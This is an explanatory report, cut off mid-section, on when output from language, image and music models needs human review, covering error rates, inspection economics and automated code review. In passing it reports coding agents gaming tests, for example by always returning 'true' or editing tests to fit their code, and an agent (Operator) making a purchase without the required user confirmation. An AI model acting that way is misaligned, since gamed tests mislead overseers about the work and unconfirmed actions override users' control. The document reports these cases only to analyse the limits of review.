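# Where LLM Output Can Be Used Without Human Review, and Where It Still Needs It

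## What using model output without human review means

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text, including computer code, in reply to a written request. Related programs generate images and music. People publish this output, run it as software and act on it as advice, sometimes without anyone looking at it first. Human review means that a person checks the output before it is used. Whether a use needs review depends on how often the output is wrong (the error rate), how much harm an uncaught error does (its severity), what share of errors a reviewer would catch (the detection rate) and what the reviewer's time costs. These figures differ greatly between a song, a software patch and a legal brief.

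### How a model produces its output

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. At any temperature above zero, the same request can give different answers, because a different token early on changes the probabilities for everything after it.

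A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which the model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 answered a prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The post traces the variation to the server, which processes many users' requests together. The number of requests in a batch changes the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers, and the tiny difference in the sum can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. When the researchers kept that order constant,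 all 1,000 answers matched. This makes output repeatable but no more accurate, so a model that gives a wrong birthplace would now give it every time.

Unlike LLMs, most image generators start from random noise and refine the whole picture in steps until it fits the request. Different starting noise gives a different picture, and reusing the same noise with everything else unchanged usually gives the same picture. Some music generators draw units of encoded sound in sequence, much as an LLM draws tokens, while others refine noise. For review, the larger difference is what counts as an error. A song or an illustration usually makes no factual claim, so an error is something the audience rejects, such as a hand with six fingers, and a person can often see or hear it in seconds. This changes when someone presents the picture as a diagram or a news photograph, because it then makes factual claims.

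Text that makes claims is harder, because false sentences read as smoothly as true ones. False content presented as fact is usually called hallucination or, more plainly, fabrication. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three dates, all wrong. This example doesn't establish an error rate, but their explanation is general. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a model can't work out a date that appears once or never in the training text from the other dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their analysis predicts that a model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

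Later training could in principle teach a model to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages it. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a one-in-365 guess at a birthday scores better on average than abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their ratings rewards confidence. However, the survey of causes in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites work in which larger models were reasonably good at estimating whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions were right. If such estimates are also reliable on ordinary work, a reader could use them, unlike fluency, to decide which answers to check.

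### The forms of checking

"Without human review" has no single meaning, because people check output at several different points.

The earliest form of human review is selection, in which someone generates several outputs and keeps the best. The audience never sees the failures, which can make a mediocre generator look excellent. If each attempt independently succeeds 70% of the time, at least one of five attempts will succeed 99.8% of the time, but all five will succeed only 17% of the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between measures of at least one success and measures of success on every attempt. Without selection, the success rate falls from 99.8% towards the 70% of a single attempt.

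Correction means that a person edits an output, for example by changing a date, rewriting a function or deleting a paragraph. Approval means that a person says yes or no before the output takes effect. Either can happen without the other. Aalto University's teaching page *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* describes the difference as one between checking quality and preserving authority. A manager who signs a letter without verifying any of it has only preserved authority. Approval also needs software that enforces it. Rabanser and colleagues recount how a newspaper columnist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs. Operator was an agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser. It made a $31.43 purchase without the user's confirmation, which OpenAI's safeguard required before any purchase.

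An audit checks a sample of output after release. It cannot withdraw the errors, but it does estimate how many there are. The remaining option is to leave checking to the user, usually with a disclaimer. New York City's chatbot for business owners shows the weakness of relying on users to check. According to Rabanser and colleagues, ten journalists asked it the same question in 2024 and received differing incorrect answers. A business owner who asks only once would not see that the answers vary.

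A shop employee may pick the best of ten captions and post it unedited, which is selection without correction. A software team may merge code as soon as it passes an automated check (a test, rule, proof checker or second model that accepts or rejects output without a person) and read a sample of the merged changes each week, so people audit the code but don't approve it before it is merged. A publisher who posts every generated article with a warning at the foot leaves all the review to readers. All three might describe their output as unreviewed, but a good record for one is weak evidence about the others.

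### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the error rate, d the detection rate, L the loss from each uncaught error and c the cost of reviewing one output. Review prevents an expected loss of p × d × L per output, so it pays when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose that 5% of a shop's generated product captions contain an error, that a reviewer catches 70% of those errors, that each uncaught error costs the shop $2, and that each check costs $0.50. Review then saves 0.05 × 0.7 × $2 = $0.07 per caption, for a net loss of $0.43. The error rate would have to exceed about 36% for review to save money. Now suppose that 2% of generated court filings contain a serious error, that a reviewer again catches 70% of them, that each uncaught error costs $20,000, and that each check costs $150. Review then saves 0.02 × 0.7 × $20,000 = $280 per filing, $130 more than it costs. The filings need review despite their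 lower error rate because each uncaught error costs 10,000 times as much.

However, the filing result depends on how often the reviewer catches errors. If the detection rate is below 37.5%, the $150 check costs more than it saves. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can lower that rate.

Factories have used a version of this rule for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming derived it for incoming parts, assuming for simplicity that inspection catches every defect. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) repeats his example of a television maker that spent $0.30 to test each circuit, when repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30. Testing every circuit would have saved money only if more than 1% were bad. The actual figure was 0.015%, so the company wasted about $0.30 a circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits.

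Deming's rule is to inspect every part or none. In a uniform stream, checking each part has the same expected saving, so if checking one is worthwhile, so is checking the rest. Checking only some outputs makes sense when they differ in risk and someone can tell which are riskier. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four model families on document work in finance. A person had to read every answer from a tool that gave no confidence level, and 49% of the answers when the tool had to cite sources and give a confidence level. However, three of the 20 set-ups with these requirements let through more errors than the 1% limit allowed.

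"No inspection" in Deming's sense still includes an audit. The quality engineer Emmanuel Papadakis stressed in 1985 that Deming's criterion assumes continuous monitoring, so that nobody lets through a batch made while the process was out of control. In several of his manufacturing cases, the process never became good enough to stop inspecting every item. The assumption of continuous monitoring seems even less safe for a language model, because a vendor can replace the model behind a service without the customer changing anything.

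Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) give a fuller mathematical version in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, catching an error is worth only the worker's chance of redoing the task correctly, minus the effort of redoing it. Detection also increases with effort at a diminishing rate, so d and c rise together. The first minutes of checking find the obvious mistakes, and deeper checks take more effort and find less.

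### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation treats each output separately, but errors are often correlated. A misunderstanding of one product line can put the same false statement into thousands of captions. Correlated errors also make checks less effective. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors will together miss 9% if their mistakes are independent, and 30% if they miss the same ones. Language models tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors. When the researchers used one model to grade another, the grader marked wrong answers as correct when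 they matched its own.

Taking a majority vote among models does not necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

The rule has a different problem with very large losses. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2 billion as equal to a certain loss of $2,000, which makes it a poor guide for a company that a $2 billion loss would destroy. If L has no known upper limit, the average is of little use. Rabanser and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear engineers assess the probability of a failure separately from its consequences, and may prefer a part that often fails harmlessly to one that rarely fails but kills people when it does.

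L also depends on whose loss is counted. In the court filing example, if the person deciding whether to check stands to lose only $5,000 from an error and the client bears the rest, the check saves that person $70 and costs $150, so skipping it is rational. Huang and colleagues show that this gap between the decider's loss and the total loss can by itself make an institution worse off after it adopts AI, even when the worker is not lazy and makes no misjudgment. Their result is theoretical, but the mechanism is ordinary. A publisher's L may not include any of the harm to a defamed stranger or a misinformed patient.

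### What a clean record supports

Using the rule requires an estimate of p, which people often base on a run of outputs without errors. By the rule of three, n independent outputs without an error show, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of n error-free outputs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives roughly 3/n. So 300 error-free outputs support a bound of 1%, and 3,000 support a bound of 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that the exact number for a 1% bound is 299.

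The invented cases therefore need very different amounts of evidence. Seven clean captions in a row would be enough to show that the shop's error rate is below its 36% threshold. The law firm would need about 280 clean filings in a row to show that its error rate is below its threshold of roughly 1.1%.

How much a record without errors shows also depends on how well the reviewer detects them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a 2007 guide for medical researchers, warns that zero detected events do not show that a treatment is harmless, and raises the question of how thorough the detection was. If the reviewer who passed 300 outputs catches 70% of errors, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.4%. That bound applies only to the kind of case in the sample. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) used four language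 models to turn plain descriptions into a formal engineering notation, and all 604 cases ended up passing an automated conformance check. This supports a failure rate below about 0.5%, but only for similar cases and for failures that the check can detect.

Failures can also be concentrated in inputs that the sample misses. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, ran a small model, gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, through many variants of one arithmetic question about juggling balls. About 82% of its failures came when one fraction in the question was 2/7. The rule of three remains valid for a random sample of the real requests, but a tester who tried only halves and quarters would see almost no failures and learn little about how the model handles sevenths.

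### Four views

Some people argue that creative work can be used unchecked because a weak picture or poem does little harm. Others argue that automated checks can replace human code review. More cautious people hold that factual and professional work needs a person who is accountable for it. Critics of human review argue that people miss too many errors for their approval to offer much protection. Much of the disagreement is about how consistent a system's output is between runs, whether automated checks suffice, whether reviewers catch errors, and whether anyone can identify the risky outputs in advance.

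## Creative work: the case for releasing it unchecked

Most poems, songs and illustrations make no factual claims, so a bad one may waste only a few seconds of somebody's attention. When the loss (L in the break-even rule) is that small, checking isn't worth the effort even if most of the output is poor. Someone who generates a birthday verse for a friend, for example, gains almost nothing by asking a second person to approve it.

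Another argument for skipping review is that the audience can do the selecting. An editor who rejects a song is guessing that listeners won't like it, whereas listeners can play it and find out. Distribution costs very little, so a person could release a hundred songs without hearing them first. The argument is stronger if people like a model's work as much as a human's when they don't know who or what made it, because a reviewer would then have few failures to catch. Researchers have run several blind tests of this.

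### Poetry and prose

The best-known early result comes from a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery. They took five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and had ChatGPT-3.5 write five more in each poet's style. They showed 1,634 people the ten poems for one poet and asked which ones a human had written. The participants did slightly worse than chance (Davis 2024, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*). A separate group of 696 people rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, such as rhythm and originality. According to *Shakespeare or ChatGPT?*, a Scimex press summary, people who knew nothing about the authorship rated the AI poems higher than the human ones. People who believed they were reading AI poems gave lower ratings on 13 of the 14 qualities, whoever had written the poems.

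Porter and Machery used the first five poems that ChatGPT produced for each poet, without selecting for quality, so their study is unusually relevant to unchecked release. However, 90.4% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest that these readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, accepts that explanation but still thinks the AI poems are terrible. He found almost no original thoughts or phrases in the fifty poems. For example, one Ginsberg imitation calls art a beacon of hope that "helps us to cope and to cope".

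He also found that the two sets are easy to separate. His rule assigns a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet or a series of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. It classifies about 88% of each set correctly. Readers could probably have worked out a similar rule from a few examples, so newcomers who fail to spot AI poems may improve as they see more of them.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used more demanding readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They paid 28 writers from leading American creative-writing master's programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared unlabelled pairs of excerpts,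 one by a human and one by an AI. The writers never judged their own work.

With prompting alone, the trained readers strongly preferred the human excerpts for writing quality, while the general readers preferred the AI ones. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. After that, both groups preferred the AI excerpts. Trained readers had an estimated 58% chance of choosing the AI excerpt for quality, and general readers had a 70% chance. The paper mostly reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic. The 58%, for example, appears as 1.87. The ratio of 0.13 for trained readers under prompting alone means that they chose the AI excerpt about 27% of the time.

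Disagreement among the readers may matter more for review than the averages do. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, the general readers scored 0.08 and the trained readers 0.41 when they judged the quality of prompted excerpts. If ordinary readers hardly agree on which of two competent passages is better, an editor's choice can't predict much about what any one of them will like. This is good evidence for leaving matters of taste to the audience, but it wouldn't extend to a garbled passage, which most readers would presumably reject.

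A larger test followed in March 2026, when Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson published a quiz in the *New York Times*. More than 86,000 readers took part, and 54% preferred the AI passages, as Chakrabarty and colleagues report in a later version of their paper. But the design favoured the model. According to *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post that quotes the quiz's instructions, the AI (Claude) chose an existing piece of strong writing and then wrote its own version. The blogger thought some of the human samples were not especially good. Claude also started with a subject and a structure that somebody had already worked out, so the 54% is weak evidence about stories that a model invents from scratch.

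### Music and images

The most widely quoted figure for music is that 97% of people can't tell AI songs from human ones. It comes from an Ipsos survey of 9,000 adults in eight countries, conducted in October 2025 for the streaming service Deezer (2025). Each person heard three tracks, two of them AI-generated, and tried to say which were which. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) says all three were rock and the human one was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

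The survey included many people but very few tracks. The 97% failure rate is also worse than guessing. A person who tossed a coin for each track would get at least one wrong 87.5% of the time, and a person who knew that exactly one track was human and picked at random would be wrong 67% of the time. So the clips may have misled people in a consistent direction, perhaps because a 55-year-old recording sounded odd to them. Or the survey may have counted "don't know" as a failure; Deezer's announcement doesn't explain the scoring. Deezer also promotes its own AI-music detector, so it benefits from a result in which listeners fail.

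Older generators did worse. In *Generating rhythm game music with jukebox*, 32 respondents correctly identified the source of short excerpts 66% of the time and rated the human music as more musical, at 3.83 against 2.85 for the generator Jukebox. For pictures, *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias* reports that participants could not reliably tell human-made images from AI-generated ones and liked the AI ones more. *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, an overview of such studies, reports that accuracy can be near chance even among people who say they are very sure.

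However, people may fail to detect AI work without thinking it is good, just as a listener may fail to tell two mediocre rock songs apart. The results also come from audiences who didn't know the source, and many people want to know. In the Deezer survey, 80% wanted labels on fully AI-generated music, and 45% of streaming users wanted to filter it out. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't show whether readers would keep their preference once they knew. Using blind results to justify unchecked release therefore relies partly on the audience not finding out that AI made the work.

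### First outputs and chosen outputs

A blind test supports unchecked release only if the researchers used whatever the model produced first. Porter and Machery did, but Chakrabarty and colleagues repaired the fine-tuned excerpts. When an excerpt repeated an author's words verbatim or left out required content, which they describe as rare, they generated another. They also checked by hand that no copied text remained, then had GPT-4o correct the grammar and any awkward or inconsistent passages. Their most favourable result is therefore for text that GPT-4o had proofread and a person had checked for copying. Deezer didn't say in its announcement how the two AI songs were chosen.

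A little selection can change a result a great deal. Suppose 30% of a generator's images are good enough to use. If someone makes eight independent images, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7⁸, or about 6%, so they have a 94% chance of finding at least one good image when they look through them. If they post all eight unseen, between five and six will be bad on average, and the chance that all eight are good is about one in 15,000.

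The 94% figure holds only if each draw is independent. In practice, some requests are harder than others. If half of all requests succeed 50% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the average is still 30%, but eight draws produce a usable image for only 78% of requests. If 30% of requests always work and the rest never do, eight draws are no better than one, because selection doesn't help with a request that the generator can't handle.

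The 30% here is an assumption, and preference tests can't supply the real figure because participants choose the better of two works without saying whether either is fit to publish. The tests also don't cover the errors that matter most in commissioned pictures, which are factual mismatches with the order, such as a concert poster that misspells the band's name or shows the wrong number of musicians. If a generator meets each of ten requirements 97% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all ten only 74% of the time. Software can check some requirements, for example by comparing the lettering with the words requested, but a person would have to check others, such as a request that the drummer look bored.

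The time selection takes also differs by medium. A person can reject seven bad pictures out of eight in perhaps ten seconds, but listening to eight three-minute songs takes 24 minutes, and reading eight novels takes weeks. Releasing a single picture unchecked therefore saves almost no time, and even a small L can justify a glance. Skipping the check saves substantial time for long works, or for people who release so much that nobody could look at it all.

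### Sameness across many works

A reviewer who approves works one at a time can't see how much they resemble each other. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also close, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

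The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described the answers as two groups, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute this description and much of the rest of the study. They point out that two answers to the same request will be alike simply because they share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but nobody collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unclear whether models repeat themselves more than people do.

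In their own data, 80.5% of 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI compared time to a river. This is close to a worst case, because time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested. But it shows why reviewing each output separately misses the repetition. If 20 people each generated a metaphor about time for the same poetry magazine, about 16 would submit one about a river. Any one of these may be a good line, and a reviewer who saw only that one would have no reason to object, but an editor who read all 20 would notice how many were alike.

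This sameness also makes it less useful to generate several answers and pick the best. Much of the variety in the 750 answers came from five of the models, which often replied with a list of several metaphors. Someone who asks one of the other models eight times may well get eight river metaphors. Changing the request is more useful, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably increased the measured variety. A publisher could also have software compare each new piece with everything it has already released. Neither step requires a person to approve each work, so sameness is only a weak reason to check every item, though it does justify checking the collection as a whole.

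### Book-length fiction

The claim that creative work has no facts to get wrong is least true of novels, which must stay consistent with the facts they establish. If a character loses an arm in chapter three, she can't play the violin in chapter twenty. Blind tests have not covered this because their passages are short. FlowingData (2026) made the same point about the *New York Times* quiz and guessed that longer passages would favour human writers for now. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that a language model could not yet balance coherence, quality and plot over thousands of words without human steering, though they expected this to change. Their judgment may already be out of date.

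Length is a problem even for a good model. A 100,000-word novel contains about 222 passages of 450 words. Suppose that each passage has a 1% chance of contradicting something earlier in the book, and that these chances are independent. The novel then has an 89% chance of containing at least one contradiction. For a 90% chance of no contradictions, the rate would have to fall to about one passage in 2,100. A reader who compared a model with the 1% rate to one with the lower rate, one pair of passages at a time, would not notice the difference.

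Checking a novel is slow, but it costs little compared with what generation saves. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that one of their trained writers would earn $25,000 for a manuscript of this length. Fine-tuning a model on an author's work and generating the same number of words cost a median of $81, before any editing. A person reading at 250 words a minute needs just under seven hours to read the book, which costs about $330 at $50 an hour. That is four times the cost of generation and just over 1% of the writer's fee. A publisher that skips this reading risks errors much more obvious than a forgotten injury. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention a fantasy novel that went on sale still containing the author's request that the AI imitate another writer's style, which a single attentive reading would have caught.

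### Copied works and real people

Creative output can do serious harm without stating anything false. In Porter and Machery's test, ChatGPT was asked for a poem in the style of Chaucer and returned the opening of the *Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing. Davis also found that one of the Dickinson imitations began with an entire stanza by Dickinson, and that a Byron imitation opened with Byron's most famous line. At least three of the 50 poems therefore contained word-for-word quotation. This copying harmed nobody, because the poets have been dead for more than a century. If the model had copied a living poet, the person who published the poem could face a copyright claim, which would raise L from a few seconds of boredom to a legal bill.

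People may well like a copied stanza better than an original one, so readers' preferences are no safeguard against copying. A reviewer who checks only for quality may approve the copy for the same reason. Text-matching software is likely to catch more copying than a person who hasn't memorised the original, but it needs the original for comparison and would miss a close paraphrase or a borrowed plot.

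The harm from imitating a real person tends to grow as the imitation improves. A convincing copy of a singer's voice can draw away her listeners and attach her name to words she never sang. The law firm Venable (2026) lists impersonation and misleading artist pages among the tactics that accompany mass uploads of AI music. A realistic sexual image of a real person made without their consent is more serious still. It might pass every test of artistic quality, but it injures that person as soon as others see it, and an audit after release can't undo the injury.

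Software can detect much of this harm in the request, before the model generates anything. It can refuse a request that names a real singer or asks for a nude picture of a classmate. This is cheaper than reviewing outputs, and it spares reviewers from having to view the images. But users can describe a person without naming her, and the Chaucer example shows that a model may copy when the user asked only for a style. So a service that lets people publish images of strangers still has a reason to check outputs, even if it doesn't care about their quality.

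### Release in bulk

Music streaming is the clearest large-scale trial of leaving selection to the audience. Deezer's detector counted about 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025 and almost 75,000 a day by April 2026, or 44% of all new tracks, according to TechCentral.ie (2026). If each track lasts three minutes, listening to one day's AI uploads would take 3,750 hours, which would fill eight-hour shifts for about 470 people. Human review of every track is possible, but it would cost far more than most of the tracks will ever earn.

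Few people seem to be choosing AI-generated music. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports that AI tracks made up 1% to 3% of streams in April 2026, and that about 85% of those streams were fraudulent, meaning that someone used bots or other tricks to inflate the count. Genuine plays of AI tracks were therefore between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams. By comparison, Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* gives a fraud rate of 8% across the whole catalogue in 2025. These are Deezer's own measurements, and they don't prove that listeners rejected the songs, because most new tracks attract few plays and Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. DW's *AI music creates unease as it tops the charts* (2025) describes some of the most-streamed artists on Spotify as AI-generated projects. But audiences picked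 those few acts from an enormous number of uploads, so they are weak evidence about the typical track.

The fraud matters because streaming services usually pay artists from a shared pool, in proportion to their streams, so fake plays take money from musicians with real listeners. Venable argues that the main risk is this change in incentives, more than the abundance of songs. The case for unchecked release is flawed here because it covers only the harm to listeners, who lose a few seconds to a weak song. With 75,000 tracks a day, a fraudster can spread fake plays widely enough that no single track looks suspicious. Hiring people to approve songs by ear wouldn't help much, because bots can play good songs too.

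Deezer responded with automated checks and left the music up. It began labelling fully AI-generated tracks in June 2025, and by November it was removing them from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. It also withheld royalties for streams it identified as fraudulent, which Deezer says it does for human-made music too. This is a reasonable approach for songs, because people can still release them without anyone listening first, while the platform limits how far they spread and whether fake plays earn money. But the detector can mislabel human musicians' work as AI-generated, so those musicians need a way to have a person review their case.

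Books raise a similar problem, though they take longer to read. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the US Copyright Office's concern that thousands of generated romance novels could reduce sales of human-written ones and make them harder to find, even if no generated novel copies anything. An editor can't prevent this by approving each novel, because the harm comes from the number of books. Literary prizes still depend on human judges, who may not detect AI writing. The *'AI mode collapse' directory*, a list of links on the subject, includes 2026 articles alleging that AI wrote prize-winning fiction, including a story published in *Granta*. If the allegations are true, the judges failed to detect the source, but they still chose the story from many entries, so its success is poor evidence for publishing the other entries unread.

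## Software: the case for replacing human reviewers with automated checks

Unlike a novel, a program can be judged by running it. An automated test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A computer can repeat thousands of these tests after every change, far more often than a person could reread the code. People who want to replace human reviewers see reading code as a slow and indirect way to find out how a program behaves. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in August that inspecting every line was never the most effective way to validate a change. He thinks the skill programmers need is confidently verifying that an agent has done what they asked.

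Their other argument is that there is too much code for people to review. Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which a colleague reads before anyone merges it into the codebase. On the code-hosting site GitHub, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to the technology editor 一色 (2026). Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that the number of changes merged each day into the main codebase at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. Reading each one for ten minutes would take 5,000 hours a day. Wang argues that whether a human read the code is a poor proxy for what could go wrong with it.

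In the break-even rule, the cost c of running a test is close to zero once the test is written, so testing is worthwhile even when errors are rare. The dispute is about d, the share of errors that the tests catch. A test detects only the kinds of failure its author anticipated, and the author may now be the same model that wrote the code.

### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls who can use a company's systems. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes StrongDM's AI team, whose rules forbid humans to write or review code. Justin McCarthy, StrongDM's chief technology officer, founded the three-person team in July 2025 with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. He had noticed that earlier models accumulated errors on long coding tasks until the program collapsed, whereas the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 tended to build on correct work.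 In his "software factory", people write specifications and describe how customers will use the product. Agents write the code, run it and revise it until it behaves as described.

The team made little progress until it added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. One was to write code that always returned "true", which satisfies a narrow test. Suppose a function decides whether a user may open a file, and its only test checks that a manager can. A function that always returns "true" passes the test and lets everyone open the file. A second test checking that an outsider can't open it would catch this, but an agent that can read both tests could write a function that recognises the two names. An agent that can edit the tests could change them to match the code.

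StrongDM replaced tests with what it calls scenarios. A scenario describes a whole task from the user's side, such as a new employee getting access to a Slack channel and losing it after changing departments. The team often keeps the scenarios outside the codebase so that the coding agents can't write code to fit them. Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back some examples from training so that they can test a model on material it can't have memorised. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares the method to aggressive testing by an outside quality team, which is expensive but very effective.

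However, held-out examples become less informative with repeated use. If agents revise the software every time it fails a scenario, they gradually fit it to the scenarios, even if they never read them. A set not used during development would give a less biased measure, but McCarthy doesn't mention one.

Much of StrongDM's software contains language models, so the same scenario can succeed once and fail the next time. The team therefore replaced pass or fail with a score called satisfaction, the fraction of observed runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. A language model can judge the runs. Suppose the team runs 50 scenarios 20 times each and 980 of the 1,000 runs are satisfactory, for a score of 98%. Twenty scenarios may each have failed once, or one scenario may have failed every time. If that scenario is removing a dismissed employee's access, the product has a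 serious security flaw despite its high score. An average over ordinary use measures security especially poorly, because an attacker looks for the one route that fails.

Even 1,000 satisfactory runs would be weaker evidence than they seem, because for a bug that always appears in one kind of use, the sample size is the 50 scenarios rather than the 1,000 runs. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of uses could still fail, and that bound holds only if the scenarios are a random sample of what customers do.

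The software also has to work with other companies' services, including Slack, Jira, Google Docs and the login service Okta. Agents built working copies of these, which StrongDM calls the Digital Twin Universe. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the copies without fees or usage limits, and can test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. According to Willison, the agents worked from each service's public documentation. Taylor later added that they aimed for full compatibility with the popular code libraries that programs use to connect to each service. This is a useful outside check because those libraries already work with the real service, but it would still miss behaviour that the libraries don't depend on. For example, if the real service took a minute to withdraw a permission and the copy did it at once, a scenario could pass in testing and fail for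 a customer.

Willison visited the team in October 2025, three months after it formed, and saw working demonstrations. He was impressed by the copied services, but called security software the last thing anyone would expect a company to build from unreviewed LLM code. He also had doubts about the cost. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on model usage, which Willison put at $20,000 a month. At $100 an hour for an engineer's time, $1,000 would buy ten hours of careful code review every day. The comparison isn't exact, because the $1,000 covers writing the code as well as testing it, but a factory at that price saves money only if it produces much more than its engineers could write and review themselves.

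McCarthy reports no satisfaction scores, defect counts or comparison with reviewed code. StrongDM did publish the code for one of its products, a store for agents' conversation histories, so outsiders can inspect its roughly 32,000 lines. There is good evidence that three people can build working software this way, but it doesn't establish an error rate.

### Responsibility for unread code

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that nobody is clearly responsible for software made this way. If an access system fails because of an error that no human saw, the customer might blame the engineers who designed the factory, the company that supplied the model or the company that sold the product. The article also questions the satisfaction score, because a model that judges the code may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it.

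The seller, at least, is easy to identify, and it could accept the loss by contract whether or not an employee had read the code. The article's point about contracts is more persuasive. Software companies still sell under "as is" terms from when people wrote and reviewed every line. These terms leave much of the loss with the customer, which lowers the seller's own L and makes skipping review look cheaper than it is. A seller confident in its automated checks could offer a warranty tied to its satisfaction scores or the range of its scenarios. According to the article, nobody has done this, partly because insurers have no category for such software. Customers also couldn't easily judge the offer, since no industry standard defines an adequate score.

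The article also warns that if nobody has read the code for years, nobody may know why it failed or how to fix it. Agents can also read code and trace faults, so how serious this problem is depends on how well they can diagnose programs that no person understands. An engineer dealing with an outage at night would still find it hard to judge whether an agent's explanation is right.

### Anthropic's Claude Ship

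Anthropic has moved in stages towards merging code without human approval. In March, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced agents that look for bugs in pull requests but leave approval to people. In November, *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) announced automated approval for pull requests that a team's policy allows.

Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) describes the three parts of Claude Ship. Code Review examines a pull request against the rest of the codebase, tries to verify its own findings and posts them. PR Steward deals with failing tests, reviewers' comments and conflicts with other people's changes, then posts a note of what it changed and how to undo it. Osmani (2026) explains in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that these jobs are tiny but each one interrupts a programmer. PR Steward can't approve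 or merge anything. Claude Approvals reads a policy that the team keeps in a file with its code, and either approves the change or sends it to a person.

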